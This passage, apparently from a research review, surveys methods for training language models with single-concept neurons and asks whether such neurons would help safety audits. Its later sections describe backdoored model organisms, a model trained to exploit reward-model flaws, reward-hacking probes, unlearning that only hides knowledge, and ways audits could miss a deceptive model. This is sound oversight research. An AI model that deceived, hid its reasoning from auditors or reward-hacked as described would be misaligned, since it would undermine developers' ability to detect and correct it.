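So rewarding readable units does not always harm a model. But fine-tuning starts from a network that already works, whereas Leavitt and Morcos applied their reward throughout training. The score also depends on the image model used to measure similarity. If that model rates two unrelated things as similar, training will reward a unit for responding to both.

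### Softmax linear units

Anthropic tried changing how neurons fire in 2022, before most researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, makes the neurons in a layer compete. A function called softmax converts the layer's activations into shares that add up to 1, with larger activations getting disproportionately large shares. SoLU then multiplies each activation by its share:

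SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 across four neurons barely change, whereas activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1 each shrink to a quarter. A feature that relies on one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons becomes much weaker.

On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales each list of activations to a standard size, restored the lost performance. SoLU models then performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size, at every size up to about 50 billion parameters.

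The researchers compared readability by looking at 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. But at 64 layers the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

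The readable neurons included three that responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. Another responded to numbers only when they counted people. Elhage and colleagues also saw neurons split into more specific ones as models grew. For example, a small model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, where a larger model had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters.

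LayerNorm probably restored performance partly by undoing what SoLU was meant to do. It scales up weak patterns spread over many neurons until they are as strong as any other, so features that SoLU had suppressed can still reach the next layer. To look for signs of this, one researcher sorted about a thousand text examples that activated a neuron that seemed to represent "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded.

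An auditor who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm would miss these features and might think they fully understood the layer. Barez and colleagues infer from SoLU that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, because features can pass through another part.

The team later became pessimistic about its own test because the test ignored weak activations, which is a particular problem when a method works by making the strong ones cleaner. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Anthropic researchers, examined the full range of activations. SoLU's readability figures also look dated now, since Cammarata's 90% estimate is for a model with an ordinary activation function, though he used a different standard.

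### Would models do better without single-meaning neurons?

Some researchers want to discourage single-meaning neurons because they think such neurons limit models' performance. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, note that these neurons seem to become rarer as models grow. They suspect that this decline helps explain why larger models perform better, and that speeding it up during training might improve a model.

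To find the neurons cheaply, they score each activation z by its distance from the neuron's average:

score = (z − average)² ÷ variance

The score measures how unusual an activation is. If a neuron is either on or off, its score when on depends only on how often it is on. A neuron that is on for 1% of inputs scores 99, and one that is on for half of them scores 1. A neuron that responded to Korean text and to academic citations, each in 0.5% of inputs, would also score 99. The score can therefore identify rarely active neurons, but it can't distinguish those with one meaning from those with several.

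Wang and colleagues found that neurons already known to have single meanings scored higher on inputs containing their own concept. They then tested 1,000 random neurons in each of six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the larger models, neurons' best-matching labels stood out less.

The measured decline could come partly from neurons becoming more specialised, because the labels in these tests were broad, such as French or Python. If neurons split as models grow, as some did in the SoLU experiments, a large model might have a neuron for French legal terms where a small one has a general French neuron. The specialised neuron would match the label "French" less closely.

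In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with a penalty on the highest-scoring 2% of activations in two middle layers. They compared these with ordinary models and with models trained using dropout, a standard method that switches units off at random.

| Pythia 2.8B, no worked examples given | Ordinary training | Dropout | Penalty on unusual activations |
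|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 22.5% | 21.7% | 23.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.0% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 79.1% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

On average, the penalty improved on ordinary training by about one percentage point. Most of the gain came from SciQ, where dropout did almost as well. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four answer choices, all the models did slightly worse than guessing, so small differences there mean little. The researchers had the resources for only a tenth of Pythia's usual training. They also applied the penalty to the output of whole transformer blocks, so it did not act directly on the MLP neurons that auditors would like to read.

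### The case for encouraging them

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, had already disputed an earlier version of this work, which suppressed neurons in models of up to 88 million parameters. Their measure, derived from toy models, multiplies the size of a neuron's input weights by its bias. By this measure, the number of single-meaning neurons did not decline steadily with size in either the Pythia or the GPT-2 models. Pythia-410M had more than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B had fewer than Pythia-1.4B.

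The researchers also studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. This training raised their measure in the early layers of GPT-2 models. Llama models have no bias terms, so for those the researchers used a different stand-in, decorrelation, which is high when different inputs produce very different patterns of activity. Decorrelation also rose during preference training.

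They then added a small reward for decorrelation to preference training. GPT-3.5, a language model, judged whether the resulting answers met each test's goal. On a test of avoiding toxic text, the share of acceptable answers rose from 44% to 56% for the base version of Llama 2 7B and from 30% to 43% for its chat version. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose only from 56% to 57%, and it was 58% with a simpler penalty on total activity. The reward also slowed overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere.

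These results don't show that single-meaning neurons helped. Decorrelation compares the whole patterns that two inputs produce, and a rotation could mix the neurons without changing how different those patterns are. Yan and colleagues list words associated with prominent neurons in their tuned models, such as "killed", "attacked" and "injured", but the lists include no neurons from a model tuned without the reward for comparison.

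In the Pythia family, Wang and colleagues' score for single meaning falls as models grow, while Yan and colleagues' measure shows no consistent trend. Their training results are compatible, however. Making unusual activations less extreme early in training could help, and so could making patterns more distinct during later preference training. Both may work mainly by reducing overfitting. Neither experiment measured how a large model's capability changes when its MLP neurons gain or lose single meanings.

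### Four methods in one small model

An essay on the hisku blog, *Training for Interpretability*, compares several methods under the same conditions, though it has a single author. The model had six layers and about 30 million parameters, and was trained on simple children's stories. For each neuron, the author measured how evenly its activity was spread across categories of context. A neuron active only for animal words would count as specialised, and one equally active for animals, verbs and colours as highly polysemantic.

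Capability is measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The ordinary model scored 19.8.

| Change to training | Polysemanticity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise correlation between neurons | About 15% higher | About 1.5 |
| Penalise mixed meanings directly | About 20% lower | About 0.5 |
| Penalise total activity | About 5% lower | About 3 |
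| Let only the most active 10% of neurons fire | About 30% lower | About 0.7 |

The correlation penalty lowered correlation between neurons by about 40%, but the neurons became more mixed. According to the author, this can happen because one neuron can respond to mammals and verbs, and another to birds and adjectives, without their activity being correlated. This undermines using decorrelation as a stand-in for single meaning, although the essay measured correlation between neurons, whereas Yan and colleagues compared the patterns produced by different inputs.

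Penalising mixed meanings worked better because it targeted the property the author wanted. But when the penalty was a hundred times stronger than the best setting, the model's predictions became much worse and its neurons became more mixed. Someone also has to choose the categories in advance, and the penalty would miss a neuron that mixes two things within one category.

Letting only a tenth of the neurons fire gave the best result, probably because neurons then compete to fire and one that responds weakly to many things is rarely selected. The five-layer Sparse Transformer in the previous section also became more readable when its developers limited activity. In a manual check, the author judged nine of 20 neurons to have one meaning, compared with five of 20 in the ordinary model, but these samples are too small to confirm the difference.

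The limit on firing had two side effects that matter for an audit. About 35% of neurons were never active on the validation text. They may be unused, or may respond to something the stories did not contain. Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations also needed fewer features but reproduced the activations less accurately, which suggests that some features were still not separated.

### Localist language models

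In the methods so far, the meanings of units are learned in training. Developers can also impose a structure with meanings they have chosen. Diederich (2025), in *First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, proposes doing this with a "locality dial", λ. At λ = 0 the model trains like an ordinary transformer, and at λ = 1 a strong penalty discourages attention outside blocks that the designer has defined.

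In a medical model, the blocks might separate diseases, treatments and parts of the body. Specialists could choose them, or a clustering method could propose them. In the experiment, however, each block was five neighbouring positions in the text. A block might contain "the patient was given some", so it didn't stand for any concept.

The model had two layers and about 23 million parameters. Diederich trained a separate copy at each of five settings, three of which show the pattern.

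| λ | Attention spread, as an equivalent number of equally weighted positions | Perplexity | Next word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.6 | 141 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.0 | 145 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Full locality raised perplexity by 83%. Perplexity peaked at 9.81 at λ = 0.8 rather than rising steadily with λ. Diederich recommends λ = 0.6, which performed as well as ordinary training. But attention at that setting was almost as spread out as in the ordinary model, which is the main reason performance did not suffer.

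The small model predicted about 84% of the words in Wikipedia articles exactly, which is implausibly good, so the test may have been easier than ordinary next-word prediction. The performance figures come from models trained separately at each setting, although Diederich presents the dial as something a user could turn without retraining. The readability measure covers where the model directs its attention, so the experiment doesn't test whether single neurons stand for concepts.

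### Layers of labelled concepts

A labelled-concept layer, often called a concept bottleneck, is a more literal way to build single-concept units. Developers write a list of concepts, give each its own unit and train that unit on examples labelled for the concept. Later layers read these units, so the model's predictions have to depend on them. The training loss has two parts:

loss = prediction error + weight × labelling error

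The quality of the labels depends on who supplies them. Developers or specialists choose the concepts, and people or another model have to mark where each one occurs in the training text. A "deception" unit trained on another model's labels will represent whatever that model labelled as deception.

The harder problem is representing information that the listed concepts don't cover. Suppose the layer has units for "bird", "small" and "brown", but not for particular species. If each unit can only be on or off, wrens and sparrows produce the same pattern, and the model can't determine from that pattern which name should come next. A language model would need an enormous list to avoid losing many such distinctions.

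Allowing the units to take any value recovers some of the lost information but makes the labels less trustworthy. For example, training could set "brown" to 0.81 for wrens and 0.83 for sparrows, so that the unit encodes species as well as colour. Later layers could then tell the two apart, while a person reading the units would see a small brown bird both times.

Developers could instead add unlabelled units for everything the list omits. That should preserve more capability, but the model could then use those units for the concepts that auditors want to monitor. SoLU models seem to have used LayerNorm to get around a constraint in a similar way. Developers can test for such workarounds by switching off the unlabelled units to see how much the model depends on them, or by changing a labelled unit to see whether the output changes as its label predicts.

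The July 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* presents concept bottlenecks and feature decorrelation as directions for future systems. According to the review, they will have practical value only if they improve transparency without substantially harming capability.

### Gains and costs compared

The studies use different measures of readability, so their gains can't be ranked. There is even less evidence on robustness. Yan and colleagues reported slower overfitting, which is the closest result to a gain in robustness, but it doesn't test how a model handles unusual or hostile inputs. *Training for Interpretability* planned an adversarial test but did not carry it out.

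| Method | Largest model tested | Gain in readability | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for class selectivity | Small image classifiers | Units prefer one class, which need not mean one concept | Accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 25% under a strong reward |
| Reward for similar inputs (MonoLoss) | Mid-sized image models | Up to 72% of a feature's pictures from one class, from 15%, in sparse autoencoders | None reported; accuracy rose by up to 0.6% in fine-tuned image models |
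| SoLU with LayerNorm | About 50 billion parameters | 35% to 60% of neurons readable, but only 33% to 42% in the largest model | Almost none, but other features were probably hidden |
| Suppressing unusual activations | 2.8 billion parameters, with a tenth of usual training | None intended | None; about one percentage point better on three tests |
| Decorrelation in preference training | 8 billion parameters | Not shown directly | None; preference scores mostly rose |
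| Penalty on mixed meanings | 30 million parameters (small model, single author) | Polysemanticity about 20% lower | Perplexity about 2.5% higher |
| Only the top 10% of neurons fire | 30 million parameters (small model, single author) | Polysemanticity about 30% lower | Perplexity about 3.5% higher |
| Localist attention, λ = 1 | 23 million parameters (small model, single author) | Attention on 41 positions instead of 145; neurons not tested | Perplexity 83% higher |

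## Would single-concept units improve a safety audit?

Training a model to have single-concept neurons is worthwhile only if it lets auditors do something they cannot do with an ordinary model. They can already train classifiers on an ordinary model's activations, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split those activations into readable features. Single-concept neurons would help most when an auditor has no labelled examples of the danger, and least when the auditor wants to show that a danger is absent.

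### Detecting a known danger

Shone and Dunlap tested how well the neurons of ordinary open models detect harmful text without extra training or labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of it, and a readout of what its output vector makes the model likely to write. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

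The simplest trained classifier is a linear probe, which adds up many activations using weights fitted to the examples:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

A detector made from one neuron is a linear probe with every weight but one set to zero. With enough labelled examples, a probe that can use every neuron should therefore do at least as well on similar text, even if the model has a neuron for exactly the right concept.

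A single-concept neuron has an advantage over a probe because it needs no training examples. Some dangers offer few real examples, such as a model secretly working against its developers. Researchers can train a probe on lies they asked a model to tell, but the probe might learn to detect the request instead of the lie.

Examples of more common kinds of misbehaviour are easier to collect. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) in a running model. Goodfire researchers have also made the strongest case for reading neurons directly, but they trained probes for this task.

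### Reading a distributed code with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels either, and it can be useful even if a model's neurons mix concepts. It turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations as a sum of fixed directions, one per feature:

h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the strengths, to minimise:

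loss = (squared distance between h and h′) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. The strengths cannot be negative. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

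The penalty distorts weak signals. Suppose a single feature has true strength s and the autoencoder records it as z. The loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest when z = s − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 as zero. Some newer versions avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still discard the weakest ones.

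Barez and colleagues describe another problem, which they call feature absorption. In their example, a feature for words that start with S fails to activate on the word "short" because a feature for "short" already includes part of its direction. Absorption happens because it reduces the penalty. If the two directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, using both features adds a penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activations at a strength of 1.41, which adds a penalty of only 1.41λ. Similarly, a general "deception" feature might fail to activate on tax fraud because the autoencoder has a more specific feature for it.

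According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Two auditors could therefore get quite different lists of features for the same model, although both would see the same neurons.

### Tests of sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They were mainly interested in prompts unlike the ones used to train the detector. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than the SAE classifiers and needed little compute. This was despite a reason to expect the opposite, which is that a classifier relying on a few readable features might ignore the quirks of its training examples and so cope better with new kinds of prompt. Partly because of this result, the team stopped giving priority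 to basic research on SAEs.

Other comparisons found similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, warns that an SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately may be no better at the tasks people care about. An earlier experiment in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread was somewhat more favourable to SAEs. Bioweapons classifiers that used SAE features outperformed those that used raw activations in a few situations, but raw activations were a strong and much simpler alternative.

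Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later discussed the negative result with Sam Marks of Anthropic. Nanda said he had changed his mind about SAEs because other practical tests had also failed, the features had many faults, and the few successes were mostly contrived or limited to suggesting hypotheses. Marks agreed with much of this but thought the harmful-intent test revealed little about SAEs in particular. In his view, even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts might not have improved the classifier's performance on new prompts.

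If Marks is right, the result counts just as much against training models to have single-concept neurons for this purpose. A classifier using a few perfect neurons might have done no better than one using a few SAE features.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a broader change in the DeepMind team's strategy, from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. Under this approach, readable units are worth having only if they beat simpler methods at a particular task.

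Measures of readability can also be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models that had random weights and so had learned little or nothing. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a passage had activated the feature.

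In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. In a control, the researchers replaced each word given to the trained model with random noise, so that a word looked different every time it appeared. The descriptions then did little better than chance.

The features in the random copies were simpler, however, and tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in both early and late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. A feature for the token "lie" is easy to describe and would score well, but it would not help an auditor find out whether a model is lying.

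Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well individual units separate concepts, such as sports news and business news. Their score compares the range of activity a unit shows for each concept. It is 0 if the ranges are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the average score for news topics was 0.37 for the model's own units and 0.71 for the larger autoencoder's features. The increase for emotions was smaller, from 0.32 to 0.45.

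Many autoencoder features were still shared between concepts. In one test, about 18% of the smaller autoencoder's most active features were the same for all four parts of speech, compared with about 38% of the model's most active units.

The comparison probably makes the autoencoders look better than they are. Any unit whose activity all comes from one concept scores 1, so a feature that was active for a single news article would get a perfect score. The "model's own units" were also single numbers in a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons. The study therefore doesn't show that SAE features separate concepts better than the neurons Shone and Dunlap used.

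### Splitting neurons without changing the model

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits each mixed neuron into subunits that add up exactly to the original, which avoids an autoencoder's approximation errors.

The method first collects the inputs that activate a neuron most. For each input, it calculates the contribution of every unit in the previous layer by multiplying the unit's activity by the weight connecting it to the neuron. It then groups inputs with similar contributions, assuming that different concepts reach the neuron through different units. Each group gets its own subunit. If a previous-layer unit matters mainly for one group, its whole weight goes to that group's subunit. Otherwise, the subunits share its weight equally.

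One of the researchers' examples is a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. With made-up weights, the split might look like this:

| Unit in previous layer | Original weight | Dog subunit | Violin subunit | Ocean subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Strings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Waves | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a bright picture of the sea sets "waves" and "brightness" to 1 and the other two to 0. The original neuron computes 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The subunits compute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which also add up to 0.7, so the rest of the network receives the same number as before.

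Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, an image model. They scored each unit by the similarity of the images that activated it most. The average score was 36 for the original neurons, 57 for the best autoencoder and 65 for the subunits. With the subunits, the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while the autoencoders that scored higher than the original neurons lowered it by 1.4 to 3 percentage points.

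The subunits were also useful for changing a model's behaviour. In an image-captioning model, suppressing the subunits for an object, such as a cake, removed it from the caption. At similar removal rates, this preserved more of the other objects in the caption than suppressing SAE features or whole neurons did.

The evidence that the split is right comes from the pictures and captions, not from the exact match with the original model. Any split, even a random one, would match exactly as long as its parts added up to the original weights.

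The method also splits each neuron separately, so subunits of many different neurons may stand for the same concept. It can bring a model closer to one meaning per unit, but not to one unit per concept. The main experiments used vision models. If the method works as well in large language models, developers will have less reason to give up capability to get neurons with single meanings, since auditors could split neurons with mixed meanings afterwards.

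### Finding and explaining hidden behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no keywords or labelled examples to start from. Researchers study this problem using "model organisms", models in which they have deliberately planted a flaw.

Shone and Dunlap used three kinds of model. The first has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The second shows emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The third comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to the trait.

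They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original to find the ones behind the planted behaviour. They also built auditing methods that look for such behaviour in the model's weights, so an auditor does not have to guess a backdoor's trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Finetuning mostly seemed to reuse the neurons' existing functions, so labels written for the original model should still be useful afterwards.

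However, this approach requires an earlier version of the model without the flaw for comparison, and there may be none if the model became deceptive during its original training.

Auditors can also search a model's weights when its neurons aren't readable. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes WeightWatch, a method that monitors the main directions in which finetuning changed a model, however many neurons each direction involves. Across 13 models with backdoors, it flagged 44% to 100% of outputs produced with the trigger on their first appearance, and it raised false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless outputs.

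If one output in 10,000 involved the trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would produce about 120 false alarms for every real case. Readable neurons could help, because their labels would give the auditor an idea of what each alarm was about.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a complete audit as a game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the systems that score models during training, and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

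The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show that they needed to look inside the model. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had proved a good alternative to SAEs in the game. He took this as a sign that, without interpretability tools, people can understand training data better than he had realised. An outside auditor might not have the training data, and readable units would then be more valuable.

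Others in the same discussion agreed that people can often explain a model's behaviour today without looking inside it, but one reply suggested this may not last. If future models get better at hiding their reasons, the results of the 2025 game may understate the value of readable units.

### Removing a dangerous ability

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to see how most unlearning methods hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. Methods whose effect extended beyond the texts used in training appeared to work like a backdoor. The hazardous subject seems to trigger bad answers, while at least some of the knowledge remains in the model.

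WeightWatch independently supports this. In three models that had supposedly unlearned a subject, it detected 36% to 95% of the times that subject came up. It also partly restored some of the lost abilities by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations as it runs.

Readable neurons can therefore help an auditor discover that a removal has failed, but using them to carry out a removal is harder. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make a model lose one concept, such as sports news, while keeping the others. Completely switching off the relevant SAE features worked better than switching off the model's own units in only 19 of 40 comparisons.

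They then tried reducing each unit's activity according to how likely it was to reflect the target concept:

new activity = old activity × (1 − probability that it reflects the target)

This method lowers a unit's activity from 2 to 0.2 if the activity has a 90% chance of reflecting sports, and to 1.8 if the chance is 10%. With this method, SAE features did better than the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. In the test on news topics, using SAE features reduced accuracy on the target topic by 60 percentage points more than accuracy on the other topics. The difference was 35 points with the model's own units.

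This method also did much less damage to the model. In the same test, it raised perplexity by 0.2, while switching the features off completely raised it by 4.8. Even the clearer features were involved in other concepts, so switching them off was not enough to remove one concept cleanly.

Steering is a less permanent way to suppress a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. But the auditor has to know which concept to steer. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models worked no better than a random one. A direction built from the trigger did better, but an auditor who suspects a backdoor normally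 doesn't know its trigger.

There may be an easier way to make some abilities removable. Anthropic trained a model to handle virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language in separate modules. Deleting a module removed the ability about as effectively as never training on the subject, and did not reduce general performance. With a small amount of harmful training data, restoring the ability was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen the subject.

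This approach can work even if each neuron in a module mixes many virology concepts, as long as the neurons aren't also needed for something outside virology. It suits subjects that developers already know are dangerous, but it can't remove a tendency that nobody thought to assign to a module.

### What a silent neuron proves

Suppose an auditor finds a neuron labelled "deception", gives the model 10,000 varied prompts and never sees the neuron activate. This result is reassuring only if the neuron would have activated if the model had deceived someone.

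Before the test, the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model never deceives and a 50% chance that it deceives on one prompt in 1,000. In the second case, it would deceive about ten times during the test. Assume also that the neuron never fires when the model is honest. The table shows how much the auditor should conclude if the neuron never fires during the test.

| When the model deceives, the neuron is | Chance it stays silent throughout if the model is deceptive | Chance the model is deceptive, given silence |
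|---|---|---|
| Active 99% of the time | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Active 20% of the time | 14% | 12% |
| Either active 99% of the time or never, with equal odds | 50% | 33% |
| Never active | 100% | 50% |

If the code is localist, so that deception has its own neuron and cannot happen without it, the top row applies. The neuron staying inactive is then excellent evidence against deception. The auditor can also set an alarm on the neuron after the model's release, which could catch deception that the 10,000 prompts did not trigger.

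If the code isn't localist, the neuron may be active for only some deceptions, as in the second row, such as invented facts but not flattery or concealed mistakes. The third row applies if the auditor doesn't know whether the neuron is involved in the model's deception at all. Even after a million prompts of the same kind, the chance that the model is deceptive stays at about one in three, because a neuron that isn't involved would be inactive on all of them.

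Even with a localist neuron, an audit can miss deception if the test has too few prompts or too narrow a range of them. If a deceptive model deceives on only one prompt in 10,000, a neuron that is active 99% of the times the model deceives still has a 37% chance of staying inactive throughout the test. If it does stay inactive, the auditor should put the chance that the model is deceptive at 27%. If the model deceives only after a secret trigger that none of the prompts contain, the neuron's inactivity is no evidence that the model is honest.

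An auditor can learn more about which row applies by training copies of the model to deceive and watching the neuron. Barez and colleagues list three checks for SAE features that would also suit neurons: whether ablating the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect matches the label.

Ablation, or switching neurons off, can be misleading when several neurons do the same job. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looks for the neurons that make models refuse harmful requests. It notes that when one is switched off, others can compensate, so a single search finds too few. An auditor could keep the neurons already found switched off and repeat the search until no more turn up. This would give a fuller list for the kinds of deception that researchers know how to produce, but a model that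 became deceptive on its own might use other neurons. Training a model against readable units may also push the information they carried into parts of the model that are harder to read.

Marks uses the term "enumerative safety" for the plan of ruling out dangers by listing everything a model represents. He doubts that a complete account would be much more useful than a rough one, and expects that if interpretability will ever help, rough accounts should help already. This view is reasonable for detecting problems and suggesting explanations, but less convincing for showing that a particular danger is absent, because a rough account may leave out that danger.

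### Whether the labels mean what they seem to

A neuron's label depends on the texts researchers used to assign it. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A neuron labelled "deception" from its responses to novels might activate for betrayal in fiction but not when the model itself misleads a user.

Auditors can reduce this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, since its output vector doesn't change with the input. They can also write text designed to activate the neuron, as Tigges and colleagues did. Neither check shows how the neuron will behave on every input, but either could expose a label that fits only one kind of text.

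Even with accurate labels, auditors can miss a dangerous plan made of harmless concepts. In a coding model, neurons for "this file contains the answers", "nobody is checking" and "copy the file" would each be active during plenty of honest work, and only the combination would suggest cheating. Auditors can't check every combination in advance, since the neurons in Qwen3-32B alone form about 1.3 trillion pairs.

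Auditors can instead start from a suspicious action and trace which neurons caused it. Readable neurons make this much easier, because the auditor can see what each one represents and change them one at a time. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where nobody has data that separate good reasoning from bad, and estimates that only about 35% comes from finding problems nobody anticipated.

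His example is a model that might tell users either what it thinks is true or what they think is true. These policies give the same answer whenever the user and the model agree, and researchers may struggle to collect enough cases where they know the two disagree. If the model had a neuron for what the user believes, an auditor could change that neuron's activity and see whether the answer changed too.

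Marks and colleagues tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the SAE features that represented gender, without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than he had thought, but still expects interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists. One respondent questioned whether these cases will arise in practice, since researchers could spend the same effort creating the missing data.

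A model may also use concepts that people have no word for. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind result imagined that a feature labelled "harmful intent" might stand for "schmarmful intent", which nearly always coincides with harmful intent as people understand it. If the model's concept leaves out harm to companies, an auditor's tests might find the label right in 98% of cases, but the auditor would still miss a plan to defraud a company.

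Single-concept neurons don't solve this problem, because a neuron can have a single meaning and still not match any human concept. But a label can be a sentence instead of a word, and auditors can test it against the model's behaviour as well as people's judgements. The same participant suggested using a feature to predict whether the model will refuse a request. If a feature labelled "harmful" predicts refusals well except when the victim is a company, the auditor has found a fault in the label and something worrying about the model.
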